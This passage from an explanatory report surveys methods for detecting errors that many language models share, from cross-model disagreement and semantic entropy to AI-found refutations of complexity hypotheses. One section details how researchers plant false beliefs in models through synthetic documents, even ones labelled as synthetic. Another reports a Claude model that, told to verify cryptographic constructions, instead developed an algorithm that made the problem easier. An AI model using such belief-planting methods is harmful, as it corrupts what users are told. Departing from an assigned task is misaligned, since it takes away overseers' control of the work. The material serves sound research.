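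Liu had two models try every problem and added the other two only if the first two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the full panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. In a programming test, programs passed 95.2% of the time when all the models' programs behaved alike, and 52.9% when they didn't.

A second model can also score an answer without producing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the first model's answer is under the second model, and treats low probability as a sign of error. This could catch a confident error that only one model makes, but both models would probably assign high probability to a widely repeated falsehood.

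Comparing different models' answers should detect widely repeated errors best when the training data also contains a correction. One model may have learned from Bunge's footnote that a published iron figure for spinach was far too high, while another learned only the newspapers' version. Their disagreement would be a reason to check the claim, though it wouldn't show which model was right.

Disagreement between models is a more useful warning when they rarely disagree about true claims. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and two models disagree on 30% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. They will disagree on 120 claims, 30 of them false. A reader who checks those 120 will find errors two and a half times as often as by checking claims at random, but will miss the other 70 false claims.

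*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, suggests that agreement might be a warning that a question needs more checking. On its own, that warning would flag too much to be useful, since models also agree on most easy truths. A detector would have to tell false agreement from true agreement. The obvious way to build one is to train it on labelled examples of both, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if people could label the claims in question, they wouldn't need the detector.

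## Can contradictions expose an error that everyone shares?

Contradictions can expose a shared error only if it conflicts with other claims that the model accepts, so they can't reveal an error when the model also accepts everything that follows from it. In experiments, models often rejected a falsehood when pressed if it conflicted with basic knowledge, but they usually missed conflicts that took some reasoning to find.

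Suppose a model accepts three claims: 100 g of dried spinach contains 40 mg of iron, 100 g of fresh spinach also contains 40 mg, and fresh spinach is 90% water. Drying removes the water but leaves the iron, so 100 g of fresh leaves should contain only about a tenth as much iron as 100 g of dried leaves. At least one of the claims must therefore be false, which can be determined without looking up the true values. But the contradiction doesn't show which claim to reject, and the model can detect it only if it has learned all three claims and something prompts it to compare them.

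### When two models accept the same falsehood

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana use contradictions to measure how often two models share an error. They call it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

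FA = p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If p₁ is 10%, p₂ is 20% and r is 0.3, the terms are 2% and 3.6%, so the models falsely agree on 5.6% of false claims. This rate cannot exceed 10%, because the first model accepts only 10% of false claims.

To use this formula, a researcher has to know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this requirement by pairing each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, they pair the claim that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, they have an error in common. The consistency floor is the fraction of pairs on which this happens, and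 false agreement can't be lower than that.

In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs. Both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. False agreement is therefore 10%, and the floor is 6%. Someone who didn't know which statement in each pair was true could still find those 6 errors.

In the other 4 pairs, the models accept the statement that sixty-one is larger and reject the statement that it is smaller. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip. Checking for contradictions can't detect a flip, because a model that gets the pair right also accepts one statement and rejects the other. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on such a pair would make the shared error a shared correct answer without changing either model's verdicts.

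No analysis of the verdicts can get around this without some assumption about which statements are true. The only upper limit the verdicts place on false agreement is the share of pairs in which both models accept the same statement. If that happened in 90 of the 100 pairs, false agreement could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

A model is likely to flip its answer when a popular misconception is negated. A model that has learned the newspapers' claim that spinach has far more iron than other green vegetables will accept that statement and reject its negation.

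### Results from 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues turned reasoning off and tested 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used short factual statements, answers to TruthfulQA questions, and three datasets (BoolQ, RTE and IMDB film reviews) in which the model judges a claim about a passage in the prompt. For each claim, they recorded the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether that claim was true. They also used labelled claims to fit truth probes to the models' activations.

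The table shows what percentage of false agreements the consistency floor detected.

| Source of the verdicts | Short facts | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Outputs, adjusted for bias toward "Yes" | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probes | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

The first row overstates how well the method works, because many of the models answered "Yes" too often, and a model that answers "Yes" to everything contradicts itself on every pair. The second row corrects for this by making the outputs accept claims only as often as the probes did. The probes left fewer contradictions partly because the researchers had fitted them to both claims in each pair, which trains them to give opposite verdicts. On BoolQ, 73% of the probes' false agreements were flips by both models. Making a model more consistent without making it more accurate therefore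 hides its errors from this check. Contrast-consistent search has the same risk because it rewards a probe for consistency.

TruthfulQA is missing from the table because its true and false answers aren't logical opposites, and pairing them would require labels. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well the floor works on popular misconceptions.

Using probes instead of outputs reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, averaged over all five datasets. By the formula above, almost all of that reduction came from higher accuracy. The first term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation itself was about the same, at 0.25 for outputs and 0.28 for probes. The probes also had the advantage of labelled examples, which the outputs lacked.

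Pairing models from different families helped even less. With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic-regression probes, false agreement was slightly higher across families. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they come from the same family. Choosing the pair with the least correlated errors can even increase false agreement. On the short facts, that pair falsely agreed on 4.9% of false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, because its models were less accurate.

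The floor estimates how much error two models share but doesn't identify the flips, so Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' activations to pick out false agreements among claims both models had accepted. With mass-mean probes, its AUC was 0.82 on the kind of claims it was trained on and 0.64 on datasets it hadn't seen. On the short facts, checking the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious found 78% of the false agreements, but only 38% when it was trained on the other datasets instead.

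A detector that used the activations of one model did just as well as one that used two. Ordinary truth probes fitted to the same dataset did better, with an AUC of 0.90. A simple measure based on how close the less confident of the two probes came to rejecting the claim scored 0.71 with mass-mean probes and 0.77 with logistic regression. It requires no labels beyond those used to fit the probes.

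The TruthfulQA results are less encouraging. When a detector trained on other datasets ranked claims by how suspicious they were, 40% of its top-ranked claims were false agreements, compared with 36% of all the claims it ranked. Hesitation in the models' outputs was almost no help in finding them (AUC 0.53), although hesitation in the probes did better (0.69). A detector trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.80, but the clues in the wording of the dataset's answers could explain some of that.

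### Answers that change and answers that don't

A model can also contradict itself by giving different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses these differences to find answers that a model has made up. In one example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

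The method samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The semantic entropy is then

−(sum of p ln p)

where p is the share of the probability in each group. In a simple version, p is just the share of answers. If ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two, the entropy is about 1.03. If they all mean the same thing, it is zero.

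Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79. A version that measured only variation in wording scored 0.69. The method can raise false alarms when some answers are more detailed than others. For example, it marked a model as uncertain because some answers gave the exact date a television service launched and others gave only the year.

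When an error is widely repeated, the answers don't vary. If all ten answers say that spinach is unusually rich in iron, the entropy is zero, just as it is when all ten say that Paris is the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that a model learned consistently from its training data, such as common misconceptions. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the work (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

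The method might still detect some errors that the training data also corrects. If a model learned both the popular claim and its correction, and gave the correction in two answers out of ten, the entropy would be 0.5. That would be a reason to check the claim, though a reader who trusted the most common answer would still get it wrong.

### Checking the facts around a claim

A model may also answer consistently because it has memorised a fact without learning much about the subject. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, asked a Qwen3 model who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It always correctly answered Marcelo Viana, but it switched to Jacob Palis after the prompt showed other speakers agreeing on that name. Across 995 questions that the model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, misleading context reduced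 its accuracy to 33.8%.

Xu and colleagues therefore also test a model on related facts, such as what else Viana did. For each of 2,000 questions, they had a language model write related questions, then checked them, which left about eight per question. Their score, called neighbor-consistency belief, is

score = p* × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each of the m related questions correctly. If a model always gets the main question and two related questions right, and gets two other related questions right half the time, its score is 0.71. If it gets any one related question wrong every time, its score is zero.

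Among questions that the models always answered correctly, misleading prompts reduced accuracy less on those with high scores. When one misleading speaker or passage appeared in the prompt, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8% on the 35% with the lowest. The three other models showed similar gaps. Writing out reasoning sometimes made the models easier to mislead, while asking them to reconsider their first answer usually helped.

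Xu and colleagues then trained a Qwen2.5 model on 100 facts it had got wrong. Once it had learned the answers, they made a frozen copy and trained the original to answer as the copy did, even when related or irrelevant text came before the question. The model then answered 60.6% of the questions correctly under misleading context, compared with 33.4% for the better of two more conventional training methods.

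The score can't find shared errors, because it requires the correct answers to the main and related questions. One could instead check whether the model's own answers fit together, but this would favour any falsehood that comes with consistent supporting claims. A model that has learned the popular story of spinach may also have learned that Popeye ate it for the iron and that doctors recommended it to anaemic patients. The training method has the same weakness, since it makes an answer harder to change whether or not it is true. Xu and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to protect false information from correction.

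### Planting a false fact

Researchers can test more directly whether a model detects contradictions by planting a false claim in it and then presenting it with the truth. Slocum and colleagues, who taught models that cakes should be baked at 450 °F, did this with 24 claims. For each claim, they first wrote a description of a world where it was true, including invented evidence and consequences. A language model listed types of documents that might mention the claim, proposed ideas for each type, wrote the documents, and revised them to match the description more closely. For planting the claims, the documents' agreement with the description mattered much more than their realism, and making their supposed authors more or less credible had little effect.

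They sorted the claims into four classes by how hard they should be to believe:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- plausible but false earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
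- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance

Claims in the subtle class come closest to being refutable errors. They conflict with what is known about the subject, but a reader has to examine them to see why.

In one test, another language model argued against the planted claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions that the claim caused. Models that had learned the claim from documents mostly kept to it, except for some of the egregious claims, and often defended it with details from the invented background. Models that had only read the claim in the prompt often gave it up. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) combines the two methods by training a model on documents while the prompt states the false facts that the documents assume. The model accepted those facts more firmly than with prompting alone, but still gave them up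 when challenged over several turns.

Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing, and asked it to think critically and look for contradictions with other facts. Reasoning for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on how often it accepted the claims. The model switched sides while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually toward the truth when the claim was egregious but toward the falsehood when it was more plausible. In one answer about cakes, the model recalled that 350 °F was common advice and compared it with 450 °F, but still chose 450 °F, the false figure.

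Training can implant a false claim even when the documents containing it include an obvious contradiction. The researchers put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. When asked, the model could easily identify a document as unreliable from the notice. Yet training on these documents implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as training on documents without the notice. It also implanted claims at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones, so greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself.

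The probability that the model assigned to a claim before training best predicted whether training would instil it, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests. Egregious claims start with a low probability, and they also conflict with far more of what a model has learned. A claim about one golfer's career has few consequences to explain, whereas if gravity followed an inverse-cube law, a slight disturbance would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or away from it. The invented background can explain away a few consequences like this, but a model has learned about orbits, tides and satellites from many other texts.

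This is probably why egregious claims remain brittle, but another explanation could be that so many texts state the correct law. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to plant some falsehoods with many consequences and others with few, and make sure that both kinds contradict equally common statements.

In a further test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained probes on its activations to separate false claims from true ones, including claims they hadn't planted. On subjects left out of the probes' training, the probes identified most of the planted falsehoods. They missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probes also seemed to respond partly to how normal a claim was, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise unusually often.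 Some of the difference in activations may therefore come from the documents' style rather than from a conflict with the model's other knowledge.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Another approach is to search the corpus itself for contradictions. The program looks up passages instead of relying on what a model has learned, but its results show how many contradictions a model could in principle have learned from. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system that takes one statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of Wikipedia for contradictions. A language model chooses what to search for next, distinguishes people or places with the same name, and scores how likely the statement is to conflict with another.

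One contradiction concerned the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and received the title of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dated the title's creation to 1492, which would have made him a duke at birth. This fact-checking program kept searching for a passage that contradicted the table, whereas an ordinary one might stop as soon as it found a passage that supported it.

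Semnani and colleagues ran the system on 700 randomly chosen statements from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted something else in the encyclopaedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Across the English Wikipedia, this range corresponds to between 38 million and 122 million statements. The true rate is probably higher, because the system can miss contradictions. The rate of contradictions differs from the rate of errors, because a flagged statement may be the correct one and Wikipedia can repeat an error without contradicting itself.

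The researchers also collected 331 confirmed contradictions, mostly from important articles. More than half involved numbers, and 23% of the total involved numbers that differed by only one, such as neighbouring years. These are mostly slips that vary from text to text. Only 2.7% of the contradictions had to be inferred from what the passages implied. Such contradictions may be rare, or the system may be bad at finding them. Which explanation is right matters because refutable errors depend on these implied contradictions.

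People still have to check the results. On a test that included both consistent and contradictory statements, the system's AUC was 0.75. It mixed up people who shared a name, compared figures from different years, and treated rounded numbers as conflicts. It could also mistake two people's differing beliefs for a contradiction. It did better as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with search engines and other tools.

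For a shared error, searching for contradictions has an advantage over voting, because one contrary passage can reveal a conflict. In the example of the inn, the one land survey that shows an empty field contradicts all forty guidebooks. But the program has to retrieve the survey, match the plot to the site of the inn, and infer that an inn can't have been standing in an empty field. An editor would then have to decide which source to believe.

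### Which errors conflict with enough

A false claim is easiest to catch when many true claims bear on it and few other falsehoods support it. The date of the Châtellerault title was an isolated error among accurate records of the duke's life. The inverse-cube law is connected to most of physics. In both cases, the surrounding facts imply the claim is false.

An error can also be so isolated that nothing conflicts with it. For example, the recipe sites' story about the invented baker might not contradict anything else a model has learned. The model would give the same baker's name in every answer, so semantic entropy wouldn't flag the error either.

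Errors that belong to a consistent set of falsehoods are hard to catch because the falsehoods don't contradict one another. Krestnikov trained models on a coherent false rule of algebra, and they showed no preference for the true rule, since each rule agreed with its own examples. Checking related facts can make such an error look better supported unless the check extends beyond that set of falsehoods.

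The confusion between fresh and dried spinach lies between these cases. It conflicts with well-known facts, but people notice the conflict only if they think to divide by ten. The planted claim about Roman concrete is similar. Models usually kept to that kind of claim even when another model argued against it.

A model that found the contradiction would still have to choose which claim to reject. If it kept the claim that appears in the most texts, it would keep the inflated figure for fresh spinach, because newspapers repeated that figure far more often than chemists published tables. A better rule would be to reject the claim whose rejection requires the fewest changes to other claims. The model could reject the figure for fresh spinach and still accept both the analyses of dried spinach and the measurements of its water content, while rejecting either of those would mean that several chemists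 had made mistakes in the laboratory. The cake experiment suggests that models don't reliably follow this rule, since Qwen3 recalled the right temperature and still chose the one repeated in its most recent training.

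## Can a model reason its way past a belief its corpus shares?

Models have reasoned past shared beliefs in mathematics. In October 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic overturned several hypotheses that theoretical computer scientists had built on for years. No text stated the corrections, so the models had to work them out. Nobody has yet shown that a model can do the same for a shared belief about the physical world. Models trained only on old texts could be used to test this, but the existing ones reason poorly, and some later knowledge has leaked into them.

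### The exponential time hypothesis

The exponential time hypothesis is about a problem called 3-SAT. Given a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each with three variables that can be true or false, the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. Better algorithms reduce the exponent to a fraction of n. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that this fraction can't fall below some constant c above zero, so every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps. A strong version of the hypothesis adds that c approaches 1 as the conditions get longer, which would make trying every choice nearly the best possible method.

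OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm's exponent is proportional to

n × log log n / √(log n)

If we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore a constant factor, this is 0.75n when n is 2⁶⁴, 0.5n when n is 2²⁵⁶, and about 0.31n when n is 2¹⁰²⁴. The fraction falls toward zero, so it eventually drops below any c. The strong version is also false, because it implies the ordinary one.

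Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens without human input. Staff then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. Anthropic's statement on the proof's origin doesn't include the prompt, so it is unclear whether anyone asked the model to refute the hypothesis.

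Both refutations come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so the check doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the hypothesis. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in Lean means what mathematicians intend, and Szeider did this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. That version proves a weaker bound than the paper does, but the bound still refutes the hypothesis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise the work of understanding them. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October.

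Szeider also calculated that even the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so running the algorithm on a real computer could never have shown that the hypothesis was false, and a proof was needed.

### A model that refuted what it was supposed to build on

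In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute two more hypotheses, using an algorithm that Claude discovered. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. Under the hypotheses, no algorithm could lower either exponent. The new algorithms lower them to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

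These are tiny improvements. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is only 1.7% larger than n^1.9992, and the new method's extra work would outweigh that saving. But the hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent, however small.

The main ingredients of the proof were already in print. Researchers had shown that 3SUM and shortest paths both reduce to a problem about triangles in networks, so a fast enough method for finding the triangles would also give faster methods for those two problems. They had mostly taken these reductions as evidence that the triangle problem was hard, and many came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field.

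Claude found a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the other two. Claude started from a 1982 algorithm for multiplying matrices and left out the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. The reductions, used as algorithms, then also made 3SUM and shortest paths faster to solve. This closely fits the definition of a refutable error, because the literature contained what was needed to refute the hypotheses, but nobody had put it together.

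An Anthropic employee had told the model to verify and improve cryptographic constructions that rely on the hardness of a related problem, not to refute anything. The model instead developed an algorithm that made the problem easier, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session used 16 million output tokens and no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the result, and Anthropic used an internal model to certify the main theorems in Lean.

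The two researchers had come close, having already tried similar approaches with other matrix identities without success. Two public Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, later repeated the main steps in about an hour to an hour and a half. Their prompts included the 1982 paper, notes from 2023 on one of the failed human attempts, and an instruction to refute some related conjectures. Each model ran only once with the notes, but neither succeeded in three tries without them. Knowing which old idea to pursue was evidently a large part of the work, and the internal model had found that idea on its own.

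### How firmly experts believed the hypotheses

Computer scientists mostly used hypotheses such as the exponential time hypothesis as working assumptions, whereas newspapers asserted that spinach was rich in iron. A typical result has the form "if the exponential time hypothesis is true, this other problem takes at least a certain number of steps". A model could learn thousands of such sentences accurately without learning to treat the hypothesis as true.

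In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow listed the strong exponential time hypothesis among assumptions that researchers couldn't be completely confident in, though he thought nobody was likely to disprove them soon. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) argued that an article claiming to prove a closely related lower bound made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. A model trained on this literature could therefore have learned that the hypotheses were unproven and that at least one confident argument for hardness was unsound.

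Distrusting every unproved assumption would have been a poor strategy, however. Fortnow's 2016 list also included the unique games conjecture, which is about how hard it is to approximate solutions to some problems. That conjecture is true. OpenAI released a proof, with a Lean version, in early October 2026, among 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems. To detect shared errors, a model has to treat the two assumptions differently, even though the same experts relied on both and expressed similar reservations about them.

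OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). Such a system's failure to refute a claim is therefore only weak evidence that the claim is true. Suppose a reader thinks a conjecture is 80% likely to be true, and the system refutes one in ten false conjectures and never a true one. If it finds no refutation, the probability rises only to about 82%.

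### Did the models doubt the hypotheses beforehand?

The accounts of these refutations don't record how probable the models rated the hypotheses before starting work. A model can also disprove a hypothesis without having doubted it, for example by trying to prove it and finding where the attempt fails.

There is better evidence that models doubt their own correct results. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an employee told Claude to seriously attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. Claude didn't prove it, but improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that satisfy it. Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical of this finding at first and reached it after some encouraging prompts. The company suggests that Claude may have learned from its training how hard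 open problems are and how limited AI models are.

The belief that AI models cannot produce new mathematics is an unusual shared error, because many of the texts that stated it were right when written and became wrong as models improved. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also questioned their refutation of the 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses because the conclusion seemed so implausible.

That caution was reasonable. Suppose a model is 95% sure of a widely shared claim and finds an argument against it with five steps, each 90% likely to be right. If the model first treats the claim and the steps as independent, then rules out the case where all six are true, its confidence in the claim falls only to 89%, because an error in at least one step is more likely than an error in the claim. If a proof checker confirms every step, confidence in the claim should fall to zero.

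Encouragement doesn't change these probabilities. It may lead a model to finish a correct proof, but it could just as easily lead the model to keep defending a flawed one.

Researchers could now test a model's doubt separately from its ability to find proofs. They could ask a model from before October 2026 for the probability that each conjecture settled since then is true, and check whether it gives the true ones higher probabilities than the false ones. To show more than recall, its probabilities would have to be more accurate than the expert opinions in its training data.

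### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers can use vintage language models to study past beliefs about the physical world, because people now know which of those beliefs were wrong. A modern model's training data includes how the old controversies ended, and prompting the model to play a Victorian scientist doesn't remove that information.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. The paper compares it with several other vintage models, including GPT-1900, which Michael Hla trained on text up to 1900, and talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. The table shows how the models did on easy school science questions and how many historical events they could both describe and date. The science scores are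 for the base models, and the event scores are for versions further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Science questions | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 34.5% | 0.0% |

Guessing would get about a quarter of the science questions right, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, gets 77.4%. Some of the gap between these models and Qwen3-4B may come from the questions' modern wording. But if one of these models fails to overturn an old theory, the most likely explanation is that it can't reason well enough. TypewriterLM can process 8,192 tokens at a time, whereas Claude wrote 14 million while developing its 3-SAT algorithm.

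A vintage corpus may also leave out the popular error that researchers want to study. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from a collection of Harvard Library books, and none of its sources is a newspaper collection. Since newspapers did the most to spread the spinach story, the model may never have learned it. Hla's variant *GPT-1905* might be a better choice because its training data, about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, includes American newspapers.

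Most of the published examples from talkie are forecasts. *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, in The Decoder, includes talkie's forecast that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", along with a warning that a spark could start a conflagration at any moment. This is a poor test of error detection, since nothing in print by 1930 could show that the war would happen.

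Talkie predicted that in 2026 steamships would travel between London and New York in ten days, although by 1930 the fastest liners were already crossing the Atlantic in about five. Its corpus very probably contained reports of those crossings. The model seems to have reproduced an older style of prediction without comparing it with the ships already in service.

Talkie can make short inferences when the prompt supplies an example. Its developers showed it a few programs in Python, a language that didn't exist until about 1990, and asked it to write new ones. It did far worse than modern models, and all its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one, it wrote a decoding program for a cipher by changing an addition to a subtraction. The Decoder reports that the developers see this as a basic grasp of inverse functions. No text before 1931 contained that program,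 so the model made a new inference, though a small one.

### Leaked answers and hints in the prompt

If a vintage model states the right theory, that theory may have been in its training data. Talkie's corpus contains traces of Roosevelt's presidency, the Second World War and the United Nations, even though its developers used a classifier to remove text from after the cutoff date. Such text can get in because later editors add prefaces and footnotes to old books, and because library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date.

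Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards, but were catalogued under the year they started. Leaks were rare in their test, but a low average rate is weak evidence that a test of a single discovery is free of them. One misdated physics textbook could expose the model to relativity without noticeably changing a score based on more than a thousand events.

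Training a model to hold conversations can also introduce modern knowledge. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) quotes the developers' description of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this kind of training, a smaller version of talkie answered in listicles. GPT-1900 was trained on answers that a modern model had written freely. Luo and colleagues restricted TypewriterLM's training answers to words from a historical passage and a short list of function words, although Claude Opus wrote the questions for the initial set.

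The prompt can also give away part of the answer. Hla has given a pre-1900 model the observations behind relativity and quantum theory to see whether it could explain them. Choosing those observations is a large hint. If the physics of 1900 contained a thousand puzzling results, there would be about 166 million ways to pick three, so telling a model which three matter supplies about 27 bits of information. Physicists at the time had to work out for themselves which puzzles belonged together and which were experimental errors.

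Judges who know relativity can easily read it into a vague sentence about light and motion. To guard against this, researchers could also give the model altered observations, such as light travelling faster in one direction, and have judges rate its explanations without knowing which version it received. If the model rejected the aether (the medium that physicists thought carried light) equally often with both versions, its answer did not depend on the evidence.

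### Which old beliefs could reasoning have refuted?

Some historical errors could be found without new measurements. Lord Kelvin calculated from the heat escaping through the ground that the Earth could be at most a few hundred million years old. In 1895, the engineer John Perry pointed out that Kelvin had assumed heat travels no more easily through the deep interior than through surface rock. If it travels more easily there, the Earth could be far older. A model trained on text up to 1894 could in principle have found the same weakness by examining Kelvin's assumptions, but not the Earth's actual age, which researchers later measured using radioactivity.

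The aether is harder to classify. By 1905, Michelson and Morley had reported that they could not detect the Earth's motion through the aether, but Hendrik Lorentz had published a theory that kept the aether and explained their result. Lorentz's theory and special relativity predicted the same outcomes for such experiments, so that evidence couldn't refute the aether. A good reasoner could at most have concluded that physics didn't need it.

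Quantum theory drew on results that would be missing from the training data of a model with a cutoff before 1900. Planck fitted his radiation formula to new measurements in late 1900, and in 1902 Philipp Lenard reported that brighter light doesn't give more energy to the electrons it releases. A pre-1900 model can reason about these findings only if the prompt supplies them. According to its model card, *GPT-1905* was trained on texts that cover Planck's early work, but not the photon or special relativity.

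Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a harder test, which is to train a model on text up to 1911 and see whether it discovers general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911, two problems with Newton's law of gravity were known. The law has gravity acting instantly at any distance, which conflicts with special relativity, and Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the law predicts. Neither problem shows what should replace the law, and astronomers had tried to reconcile Mercury's orbit with it by proposing an unseen planet or a belt of dust.

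The model could at least have checked its answer against Mercury's orbit. A theory that yields 43 arcseconds without adjustment has passed a demanding test, and Einstein used this test in 1915, four years before astronomers measured the Sun's effect on starlight. Einstein had also published early steps toward the theory by 1911, so researchers would have to decide whether to keep those papers in the training data. But the papers were in German, and talkie and TypewriterLM learned from English text.

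The obstacle for now is scale. Talkie's developers estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as GPT-3.5. Such a model would be far weaker than those that refuted the hypotheses of October 2026. Training on mathematics problems that a computer can check might improve a vintage model's reasoning without exposing it to a modern model's opinions.

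### Reasoning without a proof or an experiment

Reasoning lets a model reach conclusions that no text states, but the premises still come from the corpus. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to the iron figure for dried spinach, 99% to fresh leaves being mostly water, and 95% to the popular claim that fresh leaves contain as much iron per gram as dried ones. These can't all be true. Ruling out that combination, as in the earlier calculation, lowers the probability of the popular claim to 53%, which is too close to even to settle whether the claim is true.

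If the model also works out that the newspapers copied one another, it might start with only 70% confidence in the popular claim. The same argument then lowers that confidence to 12%. Tracing a claim's source can therefore matter as much as doing the arithmetic.

Longer reasoning is safest where a checker can reject bad arguments. A system that tries a thousand proofs can discard any that the proof checker Lean rejects. Without such a check, more attempts also give the system more chances to find a persuasive argument against a true claim. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing one, 200 attempts will produce at least one about 87% of the time.

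A model can still work out which measurement would settle a question. A model trained only on text up to 1860 might notice that the high iron figures for spinach came from very few analyses and propose a new one, but it could not know the result.

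## Would changing the training data help a model tell testimony from fact?

Changing the training data might help, but nobody has shown this yet. The most developed proposal would store ordinary text as claims that somebody made and train a model to estimate whether each claim is true. Its designers haven't published results from a model trained this way. In simpler experiments, attaching source labels to training text made models learn faster, but that doesn't mean they got better at rejecting popular falsehoods.

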